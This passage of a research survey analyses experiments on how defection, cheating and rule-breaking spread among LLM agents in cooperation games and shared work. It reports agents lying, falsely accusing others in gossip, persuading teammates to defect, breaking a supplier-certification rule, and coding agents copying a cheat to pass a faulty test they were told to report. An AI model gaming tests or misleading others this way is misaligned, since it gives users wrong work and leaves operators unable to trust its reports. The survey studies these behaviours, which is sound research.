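El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents defect because they know some messages are hidden from them, not because they lack the information. Missing information can't be the whole cause, since agents in the ring cooperated perfectly when the prompts didn't mention the hidden messages. But the two sets of prompts differed in other ways. Agents that knew the layout were also told to consider what unseen players might have said, and then asked "Is it safe to cooperate?" According to the appendix, all the prompts that disclosed the layout included this question, and cooperation was still 82 per cent where nothing was hidden, so the question alone doesn't explain the collapse. It may have had a much larger effect when some messages really were hidden. Agents that didn't know the layout also never learned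 how many players there were, and saw no past actions of players whose messages they couldn't see.

In a star network with a liar, the ordinary agents cooperated by hunting stag 13 per cent of the time if the liar was the hub and 28 per cent if it was not. El Mir and colleagues compare these figures with the 50 per cent they recorded when one agent lied and all agents could see each other's messages, and conclude that the star makes a liar more damaging. A better comparison is the star without a liar, where agents already knew that messages were hidden from them and cooperated 24 per cent of the time. Against that baseline, a liar at the hub increased defection among the ordinary agents by about 11 percentage points, and a liar elsewhere did not increase it. Cooperation in the star was already too low for a liar to reduce it much.

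### Messages in repeated two-player games

Lorè and colleagues tested talk in more games, though without a planted defector. Pairs of agents running on the same small model, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. Half the pairs exchanged one sentence before each round. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken (under its other name, Snowdrift), the Stag Hunt and Harmony, a game in which cooperating always pays more. All four used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, in different orders. Averaged over four models and six background stories, the percentages without and with messages were:

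| Game | Agents that changed action between rounds | Cooperation | Rounds in which both defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 69 → 23 | 59 → 82 | 25 → 8 |
| Chicken | 74 → 22 | 62 → 84 | 25 → 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 54 → 15 | 71 → 89 | 15 → 4 |
| Harmony | 58 → 15 | 70 → 90 | 17 → 4 |

Messages led to improvement even in Harmony, which contains no dilemma, so they did more than help agents solve dilemmas. Without messages, 92 per cent of the Qwen agents and 83 per cent of the Granite agents changed their action after every round, whichever game they played. Usually both agents in a pair changed together, so they were not taking turns or retaliating. Messages largely stopped this alternation, which accounts for most of the rise in the averages.

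The other two models, Gemma and Falcon, behaved more steadily and give a better idea of how messages affect cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages raised cooperation by 10.5 percentage points for Gemma and 9.3 for Falcon. In Chicken, the gains were 12.3 and 6.0 points. In the Stag Hunt, where messages should in theory help most, cooperation hardly changed, but these two models already chose stag about 90 per cent of the time without them.

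Steadier agents aren't necessarily safer, because messages could make an agent persist in retaliation as well as in cooperation. Only an experiment with a planted defector would show which happens after a betrayal. A follow-up by Lorè and colleagues suggests that agents compare a partner's messages with its actions. They took recorded games and altered the partner's latest action and message. When the partner had cooperated, Gemma's choices were 12 points less consistent between rounds after a message putting the partner's own score first than after one about mutual benefit. When the partner had defected, Gemma's choices were 24 points less consistent after the message about mutual benefit than after the self-interested one. Granite showed the same pattern. This measure doesn't show whether a friendly message after a defection makes the agents more forgiving.

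Exchanging messages does not help every model. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, had agents play Prisoner's Dilemmas in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, with instructions to be cooperative or selfish. With messages, GPT-4o agents generally did slightly worse in all three languages. Llama 4 Maverick agents did better in Arabic and in most of the English games, but worse in Vietnamese. Buscemi and colleagues judged cooperation by the two players' total penalty, which is an imperfect measure because, in the harshest of their three payoff versions, the total is 10 both when the players cooperate and when one exploits the other.

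Their second game, the Battle of the Sexes, rewards two players for making the same choice, but each player prefers a different choice. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o agents learned to match each other's choices better without messages than with them. One possible reason is that players get no closer to agreement when each argues for their own preference, just as two drivers in Chicken don't when both announce that they won't swerve.

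### Public and private messages in a shared pool

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* varied how many agents received each word. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* also compares public messages with private ones, in a linear Public Goods Game. Five copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds, and each token contributed to the pool returned 0.32 tokens to every player. Before contributing, agents could send nothing, a public message to all, a private message to one other agent, or both kinds. Each cell below gives the percentage of moves with any contribution, then the average contribution in tokens.

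| Model | Silence | Private only | Public only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 (10.0) | 100 (16.6) | 100 (20.0) | 100 (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 (10.0) | 100 (10.0) | 100 (12.4) | 100 (10.0) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 (9.7) | 98 (13.5) | 100 (15.1) | 100 (15.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5 (5.6) | 31.5 (3.3) | 99.5 (15.0) | 93 (18.5) |
| Grok 3 | 4.5 (0.4) | 77.5 (12.2) | 95 (19.0) | 95 (19.0) |
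| Qwen Plus | 0 (0.0) | 15.5 (1.2) | 55.5 (5.3) | 62 (5.7) |
| Average | 59 (5.9) | 70 (9.5) | 92 (14.5) | 92 (14.7) |

The percentages considerably understate the effect because a player who gives one token counts as a full cooperator. Claude scores 100 per cent in every column, but it gave twice as much with public messages as with no messages. Private messages also raised contributions, by about half as much as public ones.

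Gemini is the exception, since it contributed less with private messages than with none. The paper suggests that private messages encourage side deals and unenforceable promises, while public ones create norms that agents follow. However, the 24-point drop may not be real, because Gemini's results without messages differ by more than that between experiments. In another of the paper's experiments, also with five copies of Gemini, no messages and no manager, Gemini contributed in 96 per cent of its moves, about 40 points more than in this one. Each condition had five runs, and the paper gives no estimate of the variation between runs.

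The comparison also changes both privacy and the number of agents who read each message. Each agent could write privately to only one other, so messages were read five times in a private round and twenty times in a public one. Experimenters could isolate the effect of privacy by letting each agent write privately to all four others. Each agent would then receive as many messages as in a public round, but wouldn't know what the others had heard. That knowledge matters to an agent that will contribute only if it expects the others to, because it can infer from a public promise what they now expect too.

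Qwen's results show that promises can raise contributions even when agents often break them. Qwen gave 5.3 tokens a round with public messages and none without them, even though it gave much less than it had announced after about a third of the messages that contained a promise.

Mixed groups come closer to testing whether misaligned behaviour spreads. With no manager and both kinds of message, a group of five different models that excluded Qwen contributed in 99.5 per cent of moves, while the five mixed groups that included Qwen contributed in 80.5 to 90 per cent. But these averages include Qwen's own moves, which could account for the whole gap, because one player in five that never contributes lowers the average by 20 percentage points.

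### Persuasion in a team that votes

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to argue for cooperation and measured how far it swayed others. They used the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. Team members take turns recommending Black (cooperate) or Red (defect) and giving their reasons, then the majority decides what the team plays. Each team gets 3 points if both choose Black and loses 3 if both choose Red. If they differ, the team that chose Red gets 6 and the other loses 6. The game lasts ten rounds, three of which count 3, 5 and 10 times as much.

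Hsing and colleagues trained the persuader, which they call a seed agent, by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on arguments for cooperating. A larger model, Kimi-K2, wrote the arguments for five scenarios, such as climate policy and vaccine sharing. In three new scenarios, teams of five ordinary Qwen3-14B agents chose Black in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Teams that included one seed agent chose it in 62.2 per cent.

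Part of that rise needs no persuasion, because the seed also votes. If ordinary agents vote independently, a team rate of 25 per cent means that each votes Black about 36 per cent of the time. Replacing one of them with an agent that always votes Black would raise the team's rate to about 45 per cent, even if nobody else changed their vote. To reach 62 per cent, the other four must each have voted Black about 46 per cent of the time. The same calculation works for two tests with Llama 3.1 8B teams, one of which included a seed trained to argue for defection:

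| Team and seed | Team chose Black, without → with seed | Expected from the seed's vote alone | Other agents' Black votes, without → with seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, cooperative seed | 25 → 62 | 45 | 36 → 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, cooperative seed | 63 → 97 | 78 | 57 → 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, uncooperative seed | 62 → 13 | 42 | 56 → 35 |

The last row is the most direct evidence here that talk can spread defection. One agent that argued for Red lowered the other Llama agents' support for Black by about 21 points, roughly as much as a cooperative seed raised it. Both effects are estimates, because agents who hear one another don't vote independently, but the team's fall from 62 to 13 per cent is much larger than one agent's vote alone would explain.

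In one of several controls, Hsing and colleagues replaced the cooperative seed with a copy of Qwen3-14B that they had fine-tuned on general reasoning problems. One of these agents in a team raised cooperation to 41 per cent, a sizeable part of the original effect, but five reached only 31 per cent, compared with 95.6 per cent for five cooperative seeds. The content of the training therefore mattered, although the 41 per cent result suggests that results with a single seed are noisy.

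In another control, the seeds could state their recommendation but give no reasons. With one seed, cooperation was then 38 per cent instead of 62, which Hsing and colleagues take as proof that seeds influence other agents through their arguments. The results with more seeds cast doubt on this. Three agents that always voted Black would give a team of five a majority in every round, yet teams with three or four seeds that couldn't give reasons chose Black only half the time. These seeds must often have voted Red themselves. Taking away their arguments evidently changed their own votes, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of arguments on listeners.

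Some of the persuader's influence remained after it was removed. In teams that had settled into high cooperation with one seed, cooperation fell from 92.6 to 64.3 per cent when an ordinary agent replaced the seed. The prompts no longer contained the earlier discussion but still showed past outcomes, so the agents may have been following the record of cooperation rather than an argument they had absorbed.

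It is also unclear how the opposing team played. According to a note in the appendix, it always defected in the main experiments. Against such a team, cooperating loses 3 more points than defecting in an ordinary round, so the seed would have been persuading its teammates to accept exploitation. But some published scores could not have occurred if the opposing team always defected. Teams with three silenced seeds cooperated half the time and the two teams' combined score was zero, yet every round in which both teams defect lowers that score by at least 6.

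Hsing and colleagues also tested a variant without voting, which avoids the problem of the seed's own vote. In this Public Goods Game, they recorded only the ordinary agents' contributions, which rose from 58.5 without seeds to 65.8 with one seed and 73.4 with four. This measures actual spread, and the effect is smaller than in the version with voting. The ordinary agents may still have been matching the seeds' contributions as well as responding to their arguments.

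### The same persuader in private trades

Hsing and colleagues also placed trained agents in Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents move around a grid and need both sugar and spice to survive. Neighbours meet in pairs, chat and agree on a trade, and then each decides whether to honour it. When all 100 agents were trained, 91.5 per cent of their encounters ended in a successful trade, compared with 21.6 per cent when none were. This shows that the training carried over to a new setting, but not that cooperation spread, because the fully trained group had no untrained agents.

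The test of spread put trained, altruistic agents among neutral ones. Neutral agents traded successfully with the altruists in 76 to 83 per cent of encounters. The success rate between two neutral agents, in per cent, was:

| Share of altruists | Whole game | Steps 61 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 17.9 |
| 20 per cent | 34.5 | 9.7 |
| 40 per cent | 30.2 | 30.0 |
| 50 per cent | 38.2 | 55.3 |

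Neutral agents treated altruists well but did not extend this to each other until altruists made up half the population, and then mainly late in the game. By then many agents had starved (three quarters in the population without altruists), so the late figures describe only the survivors.

*Alignment Propagation*, an earlier version of this work by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, attributes the difference to the channel. Seeding 20 per cent of agents is enough when seeds address the whole group, but about 50 per cent is necessary when agents negotiate in pairs. That explanation is plausible, since a speaker in a team reaches four listeners at once. But the two settings also differ in their payoffs, their size and what counts as success. The team's rate includes the seed's own vote, while the trading figures exclude the altruists. A fair test would keep the Red-Black Game and have the seed speak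 to one teammate at a time.

### Which combinations help defection to spread

Messages seem to give a defector the most influence when one speaker reaches the whole group and a vote then binds everyone. In a team of five, a defector needs to persuade only two of its four teammates to win the vote. In private trades, it has to persuade each partner separately, and persuading one has little effect on how that partner deals with others. In the Stag Hunt, public announcements help agents start cooperating, but for most models they have much less effect as soon as an agent breaks one. In a shared pool, public messages raised contributions among copies of the same model, but none of these experiments added a free rider that promised to contribute.

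The missing experiment would keep a planted agent's actions fixed and vary only its words. The agent would always defect, and in different groups it would announce this truthfully, say nothing, promise to cooperate, or argue that everyone should defect. Theory predicts that in a Stag Hunt, the truthful announcement should spread defection sooner than the false promise, while in Chicken it should make the others yield. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, neither message should affect selfish players, so any change would have to come from persuasion or from agents that care about more than points.

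Experiments also need to test warnings, in which an agent that has met a defector names it to the others. Where agents play in pairs, a warning would let them retaliate against only the defector, before it exploits them. In a shared pool they can't retaliate against the defector alone, and the same warning might lead conditional cooperators to stop contributing sooner.

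## Added rules and cooperative agents that limit defection

An operator worried about defectors can add a rule to the game, such as a fine for defecting. The operator can also change the players, either by adjusting their prompts, as with the trait reminders described earlier, or by adding agents that always cooperate. These measures may raise average cooperation without stopping ordinary agents from following a defector, and only an experiment with a planted defector can distinguish the two effects. Of the four studies discussed here, only Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, planted a defector. Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, and Tewolde and colleagues measured how much agents cooperate under added rules, and Hu and colleagues planted only contributors.

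### How a fine changes the best reply

In a Public Goods Game with a marginal per-capita return of 0.4, a player who withholds a token keeps 1 and loses 0.4 from the pool, a gain of 0.6. An expected fine of more than 0.6 per withheld token makes withholding a net loss. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so an operator that checks half of all contributions has to charge more than 1.2 per token.

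A player gains 0.6 by withholding a token, whatever the others contribute, so a large enough fine always makes contributing the best reply. Selfish players then have no reason to copy a planted defector that ignores the fine. The fine also discourages retaliation. If the expected fine is 0.75, a player who withholds a token to punish the defector loses 0.15 overall. Discouraging retaliation is useful in a shared pool, where withholding hurts cooperators too. In a paired game, however, a fine on every defection would protect a persistent defector from its partner, unless the rule exempts retaliation.

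The calculation changes if the players have to enforce the rule themselves. Suppose there are four players, and each can be expected to take 0.25 from a groupmate for every token withheld. A player who withholds a token would lose an expected 0.75 to the other three, which is more than the player gains by withholding it. If a planted agent that neither contributes nor punishes replaces one player, each ordinary player faces only two punishers. The expected penalty falls to 0.5, and withholding becomes the best reply. One defector can thus spread defection by weakening enforcement, even if its failure to contribute would not by itself have changed anyone's best reply.

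### Who pays for punishment

A player who punishes another usually gives something up to do so. In Piedrahita and colleagues' game, a player can spend one token to take three from another. Suppose four players share a pool that returns 0.4 tokens to each player for every token contributed. A player who withholds all 20 of its tokens gains 12. Five punishment tokens remove 15, which makes withholding unprofitable. If the defector then contributes everything in the next round, each groupmate receives 8 more tokens. A player who paid for the whole punishment gains 3 overall, while the other two gain 8 each without paying. Each would therefore prefer someone else to pay, much as in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Game theorists call this a second-order dilemma, because players can free-ride on enforcement as well as on contributions. In a known last round, a selfish player would not punish at all.

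*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) is the classic study of people sustaining cooperation by paying to punish free riders. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) later let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Many avoided sanctions at first, but by the final rounds about 93 per cent had chosen the group with sanctions. According to Piedrahita and colleagues, the participants contributed an average of 18.3 out of 20 tokens and punished about five times for every three rewards they gave.

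### Models that choose whether to join a group with sanctions

Piedrahita and colleagues repeated this experiment with seven copies of one model playing for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent chose a group, contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pool and received a share of the pool after it was multiplied by 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens punishing or rewarding one another. Each punishment token took three tokens from its target, and each reward token gave one. The agents saw everyone's past choices, but their identifiers changed every round, so they could punish a low contribution in the round it was made but could not track a free rider across rounds.

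Some models cooperated more over time, one increasingly defected, some hardly changed, and some swung between cooperation and defection. The last column below is calculated from the published averages. A reward only moves a token from one player to another, while a punishment destroys four, including the one spent. Without punishment, agents would have earned 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed, so punishment accounts for any shortfall.

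| Model | Pattern | Average contribution | Chose sanctions, % | Average payoff | Lost to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | increasingly cooperative | 18.7 | 99.6 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | increasingly cooperative | 14.9 | 58.9 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | increasingly cooperative | 14.3 | 98.5 | 45.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | increasingly cooperative | 13.7 | 97.5 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
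| o3-mini, high reasoning | unstable | 12.6 | 70.5 | 37.0 | 10.6 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | no change | 11.1 | 100.0 | 41.5 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | no change | 9.3 | 42.9 | 43.7 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | unstable | 9.2 | 47.6 | 43.5 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | increasingly defecting | 5.4 | 28.0 | 39.8 | 3.4 |

The four models at the top are conventional. The rest were trained to reason at length before answering, and all of them contributed less. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer in 69 per cent of its moves, and in one explanation it wrote that contributing nothing was best because its group had no sanctions to enforce cooperation. The two "unstable" results are weak evidence of a pattern because each comes from a single run.

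Sanctions were not always worth their cost. Agents running on o3-mini with high reasoning earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o agents contributed only slightly more but earned 48, because they hardly punished. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people gave more punishments.

It is also unclear whether the sanctions caused the cooperation. Agents chose their own group in every run, so cooperative models may have preferred the group with sanctions. o3-mini with medium reasoning always joined that group but still gave only about half its tokens. A fairer test would assign agents to groups at random.

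### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared several rules using the same models and the same four games: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player Public Goods Game, a Traveler's Dilemma and a Trust Game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without, played in every combination, three times each. They were prompted to maximise their own points.

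Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of playing each other again after each round, and they saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent games. In a fuller version, they also saw the recent games of that partner's earlier partners.

Under mediation, a player can hand its decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knows. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 2, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the mediator's plan could be to cooperate for both players if both delegate. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. A player whose partner delegates then gets 2 by delegating too, and at most 1 by refusing. If the partner refuses, delegating earns as much as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than refusing, and it protects the player from exploitation.

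A contract changes the payoffs directly, through payments between the players. In the same game, the players could agree that anyone who defects pays the other 2 points, which works like the fine described above except that the other player receives it. A player who defects against a cooperator then gets 1 instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does, so a player no longer gains by defecting in response to a defection.

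Each agent designed and proposed a mediator or contract, all the agents voted, and the winning proposal applied to the game. A contract took effect only if every player accepted it. The table shows the published payoffs converted to a percentage of the possible gain, where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public Goods Game | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game | Average |
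|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 |
| Reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 |

Repetition worked well in the Prisoner's Dilemma but achieved less than half as much in the Public Goods Game, as one would expect if retaliation is harder to aim at the defector in a group. Mediation had a similar problem. If one of three players refuses to delegate, a strict mediator withholds for the other two, which ends all cooperation. A lenient mediator could keep contributing for them, but the refuser would then get 2 points instead of the 1.5 it would get by delegating, so selfish players would stop delegating. Contracts can avoid this by charging only the defector. Withholding gains a player 0.5 points in this game,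 so a contract that makes a defector pay 0.3 to each of the other two removes the gain and leaves them with a reason to contribute. But a planted defector could block the contract by refusing to sign.

Contracts also had the highest average across the four games, but they did not help every model equally. GPT-4o achieved 45 per cent of the possible gain with contracts and 24 per cent with mediation, partly because it often failed to delegate. A contract can keep a group's total high while one member loses from it. In the Public Goods Game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, although its results varied widely. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated.

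Tewolde and colleagues then simulated users who switch to models that earn more. The resulting populations achieved at least 99 per cent of the possible gain under repetition, mediation and contracts, compared with about 2 per cent without a rule. This suggests that selection can favour cooperation once a rule makes it advantageous, but selection works partly by removing agents that earn little, and a planted defector stays in the game whatever it earns.

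### How punishing a defector can damage a reputation

Reputation should help agents aim retaliation at defectors, but it can also spread defection by mistake. Suppose A always defects, and C defects against A because of A's record. When D meets C, it sees C's defection but, without A's history, can't tell whether C was punishing A or would have defected anyway. If D defects to protect itself, its own record gets worse, and its next partner may defect against it. In theory, a fuller record solves this by showing D whom C was playing against.

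In practice, the fuller record led to less cooperation in all four dilemmas. Agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had just defected. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one with no history, so they weren't simply rewarding good behaviour. The amount of text may be partly responsible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with the fuller record achieved 54 per cent of the possible gain when it covered two rounds, but 36 per cent with three and 41 per cent with four.

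The effect of an added rule also depends on the game. Tewolde and colleagues also tested agents in a Stag Hunt, where they averaged 3.7 points without any added rule and almost the maximum of 5 with either kind of reputation. An agent that knows its partner has hunted stag before has a good reason to hunt stag too, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing that a partner has cooperated before gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if it also cares about its own record.

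### Gossip about a planted defector

Zhu and colleagues replaced the factual record with gossip. In their donation game, a donor could give up 1 unit so that a recipient gained 5. Nine copies of a model took turns as donor and recipient, and no pair met twice, so a victim could never retaliate directly. After each decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor, ranging in tone from praise to harsh criticism. Under Kandori's contagion strategy, a victim defects against its next partner because it can't warn anyone about the defector. With gossip, later donors can refuse to help the defector while still helping everyone else.

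If others refuse to help a known defector, withholding a donation saves 1 unit now but costs 5 when the defector is next a recipient. Cooperation can therefore pay if the discount factor is at least 1/5. Zhu and colleagues set it at 0.99 and told agents either that the game would continue indefinitely or that it would last a fixed number of rounds. They also ran a version in which both players choose at once, which makes each meeting a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same cost and benefit. The percentages of cooperative choices were:

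| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known end | Gossip, both choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 95 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 70 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | 0 | 94 | 0 | 68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 23 |

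The first four are the models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models. They hardly cooperated when the game had a known end, which in theory is the best strategy for selfish players. In the donation game without a known end, all four cooperated more often than not once there was gossip. DeepSeek's reasoning mode cooperated in every round at a discount factor of 0.99, in 80 per cent at 0.5 and in none at 0.1. This complicates the finding that reasoning models are less cooperative. They may respond more closely to incentives, and so cooperate when a rule makes it in their interest. Tewolde and colleagues also found that, when no rule applied, the newer models without reasoning defected about as consistently as those with it.

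Gossip in Zhu and colleagues' experiment seems to have worked much better than the reputation records in CoopEval, but the experiments also differed in other ways. CoopEval mixed different models, gave agents less reason to value the future, and used a game in which a cooperating agent gives up 1 point so that its partner gains 2, compared with 5 in the gossip experiment. Zhu and colleagues' prompts also told agents that the messages might affect how others treated them.

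To test whether gossip can contain a defector, Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected and never posted messages. The other agents cooperated with it less after 30 encounters than after 8, so they learned to withhold help. But cooperation with the defector would also have fallen if the agents had stopped cooperating with everyone. Ruling that out requires comparing how often the ordinary agents cooperate with each other with and without the defector present.

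A second test gives indirect evidence on this point. Two planted attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Because the attackers never donated, the ordinary agents can only have earned those points from one another, so some cooperation among them survived. However, the gap in earnings does not show how much they would have cooperated without the attackers.

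Gossip can also lead agents to retaliate against one that has not defected. In one case, a Qwen3-235B agent received a donation, announced that the donor had defected and urged others to stop cooperating with it. If others had believed this, defection would have spread even though no agent had defected first. Agents can check such claims against their own experience only if they have already met the accused agent.

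### Agents that always contribute

Hu and colleagues kept the rules unchanged and added agents that contributed everything in every round. Unlike the trained persuaders described earlier, these agents sent no messages and could influence others only by example. They made up 0, 10 or 20 per cent of ten-player groups. Agents saw either each player's contribution or only the group's average, and were told in the prompt either that the game would last ten rounds or that it would continue indefinitely. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 each played three games under every combination of these conditions, for 108 games in total.

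One planted contributor offset 2.9 of the 3.1 percentage points by which the ordinary agents' contributions fell each round. With two, their contributions rose by about 1.2 points a round. Making individual contributions visible offset 3.1 points. Visibility had the opposite effect in Ilami and Heydari's Public Goods Game, so it does not reliably help across models and designs. Hu and colleagues report no separate effect of knowing when the game would end.

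They also argue that the planted contributors encouraged free riding, but their figures don't show that agents became less willing to cooperate. In groups with two planted contributors, agents underestimated what the others would give by 5 points more than in groups without them, and gave 4.1 points less relative to their own estimate. Together, these two shortfalls make up the gap between what an agent gave and what the others gave on average. Some gap is unavoidable when two of the other nine players always give 100 per cent. If the ordinary agents gave 59 per cent, the gap would be 2/9 of the remaining 41 points, or 9.1 points, which equals the sum of the two shortfalls.

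The effect mostly disappeared when agents moved on to a single round with strangers. Their contributions in that round depended much more on the model. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, Gemini gave more, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. The effect appeared to persist only in GPT-4.1 after public games with two planted contributors, where the estimated increase was 2.1 tokens. That estimate rests on six games and covers one of many combinations tested, so it may be due to chance. Agents that returned to low contributions may still have learned something from the earlier games. They had no information about the strangers and no later rounds in which generosity could benefit them, so an agent that cooperates only when others do had little reason to give.

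These games contained no planted defector, but the earlier four-player example suggests how a contributor might limit a defector's effect. With one defector and three players who match their groupmates' average, contributions fall towards zero. If an agent that always gives 20 tokens replaces one of the three, the other two give 20, 13.3, 11.1 and 10.4 in the first four rounds, and then settle at 10. More generally, players who match their groupmates' average end up giving a fraction of their tokens equal to the fraction of planted agents that are contributors. The contributor earns 16 tokens a round, less than the 20 it could keep by giving nothing, while the two matching players earn 26 each and the defector earns 36.

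## Spread of cheating and collusion in shared work

In a game, a payoff table tells agents what each choice earns, and defecting usually breaks no rule. Agents that write code or check one another's work have explicit instructions, and what they gain by ignoring them depends on how the system accepts and rewards work. It is still possible to ask who gains, who loses, and whether one agent's cheating makes cheating more worthwhile for the next. The answers differ across the four kinds of shared work that researchers have studied most closely:

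| Shared work | Who gains from breaking the rule | Who loses | Effect on another agent's gain from doing the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems with a faulty test | The agent whose code passes | The user, who gets wrong code | None |
| Mathematics problems credited only to the first solver | The agent that claims the problem | Honest agents working on it, and the user | Raises it, because honest work may come too late |
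| Two agents checking each other's work for a joint bonus | Both agents | The operator who relies on the checks | Little or none |
| Collusion that needs a minimum number of agents | Everyone in the group, if enough join | The colluders, if too few join | Raises it until enough have joined |

### Copying a cheat that takes nothing from others

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 coding agents, and recorded the design and predictions of each in advance. Each problem contained a faulty test that agents could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Agents were supposed to report any task they could not complete, but an agent that cheated could get its code accepted.

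The system tests each submission separately, so one agent's cheating does not change what another agent can gain. Agents also have nobody to retaliate against. If cheating spreads here, agents must be imitating another agent or learning something from its cheating, such as how to cheat or whether cheating works.

It spread strongly. In teams of live agents, 94 per cent of those that saw a colleague's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect, because a cheat is more likely to appear in the record when the problem itself invites cheating. Vaid avoided that difficulty by planting cheats in the record. These are the percentages of agents that cheated, with 78 agents behind each figure:

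| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

One example produced most of the effect, and two more added little. Claude Opus 5.5 never followed the example. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and it never cheated alone.

GPT-5.6 Luna's starting cheating rate of 44 per cent is probably due to one sentence in its instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they worked alone with that sentence, and in 4 of 68 when they worked in a team without it.

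### What agents learn from a colleague's cheat

Much of the effect occurs because a colleague's cheat gives an agent working code. When nothing in the record or the instructions mentioned acceptance, 54 of 84 agents copied the cheat, compared with 4 of 68 that cheated with an empty record in the other experiment. Having an accepted cheat in the record raised copying to 96 per cent, but adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut this to 68 per cent.

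Rejecting cheats only partly protected against their spread. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34 per cent) cheated. In the nearest comparison, where the record was empty and there was no acceptance sentence, 6 per cent of team agents cheated.

An agent could have reason to copy even a rejected cheat. Correct code failed the faulty test too, so an agent trying to get its code accepted had no successful honest example to follow. It could also run the visible tests and find that the rejected cheat passed them. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread.

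In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) studied rule-breaking that takes no skill to copy. Their agents chose a supplier for a company, and an environmental rule required the supplier to be certified. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. In one condition, the agents also read that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the rule 8 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 12 per cent. When the prompt added that another company had paid a fine, these rates rose to 92 and 80 per cent.

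The expected fine can't easily explain this response. The fine equals the saving from breaking the rule, so even an agent that was certain of an audit would have lost nothing by choosing the cheaper supplier. The news may instead have convinced the agents that the rule mattered. News that another company had escaped an audit had a statistically significant effect in only two of the 12 models, lowering compliance by 41 percentage points in Nemotron 3 Super and 28 in Grok. Some of the other models already broke the rule so often that their compliance could hardly fall further.

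Warnings from honest agents worked well in Vaid's experiments if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. In a team whose record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, one warning in the chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another experiment where agents were warned, 82 per cent cheated when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when it didn't. Seeing the cheater's example influenced the agents, but adding a message from the cheater recommending the cheat made almost no difference, as 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 without it.

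*Mind Viruses* (2026) examines the opposite case, in which agents spread ideas and goals by persuading one another. The ideas also did not spread to agents that had read an explicit warning about self-propagating ideas.

### Carrying a cheat to the next task

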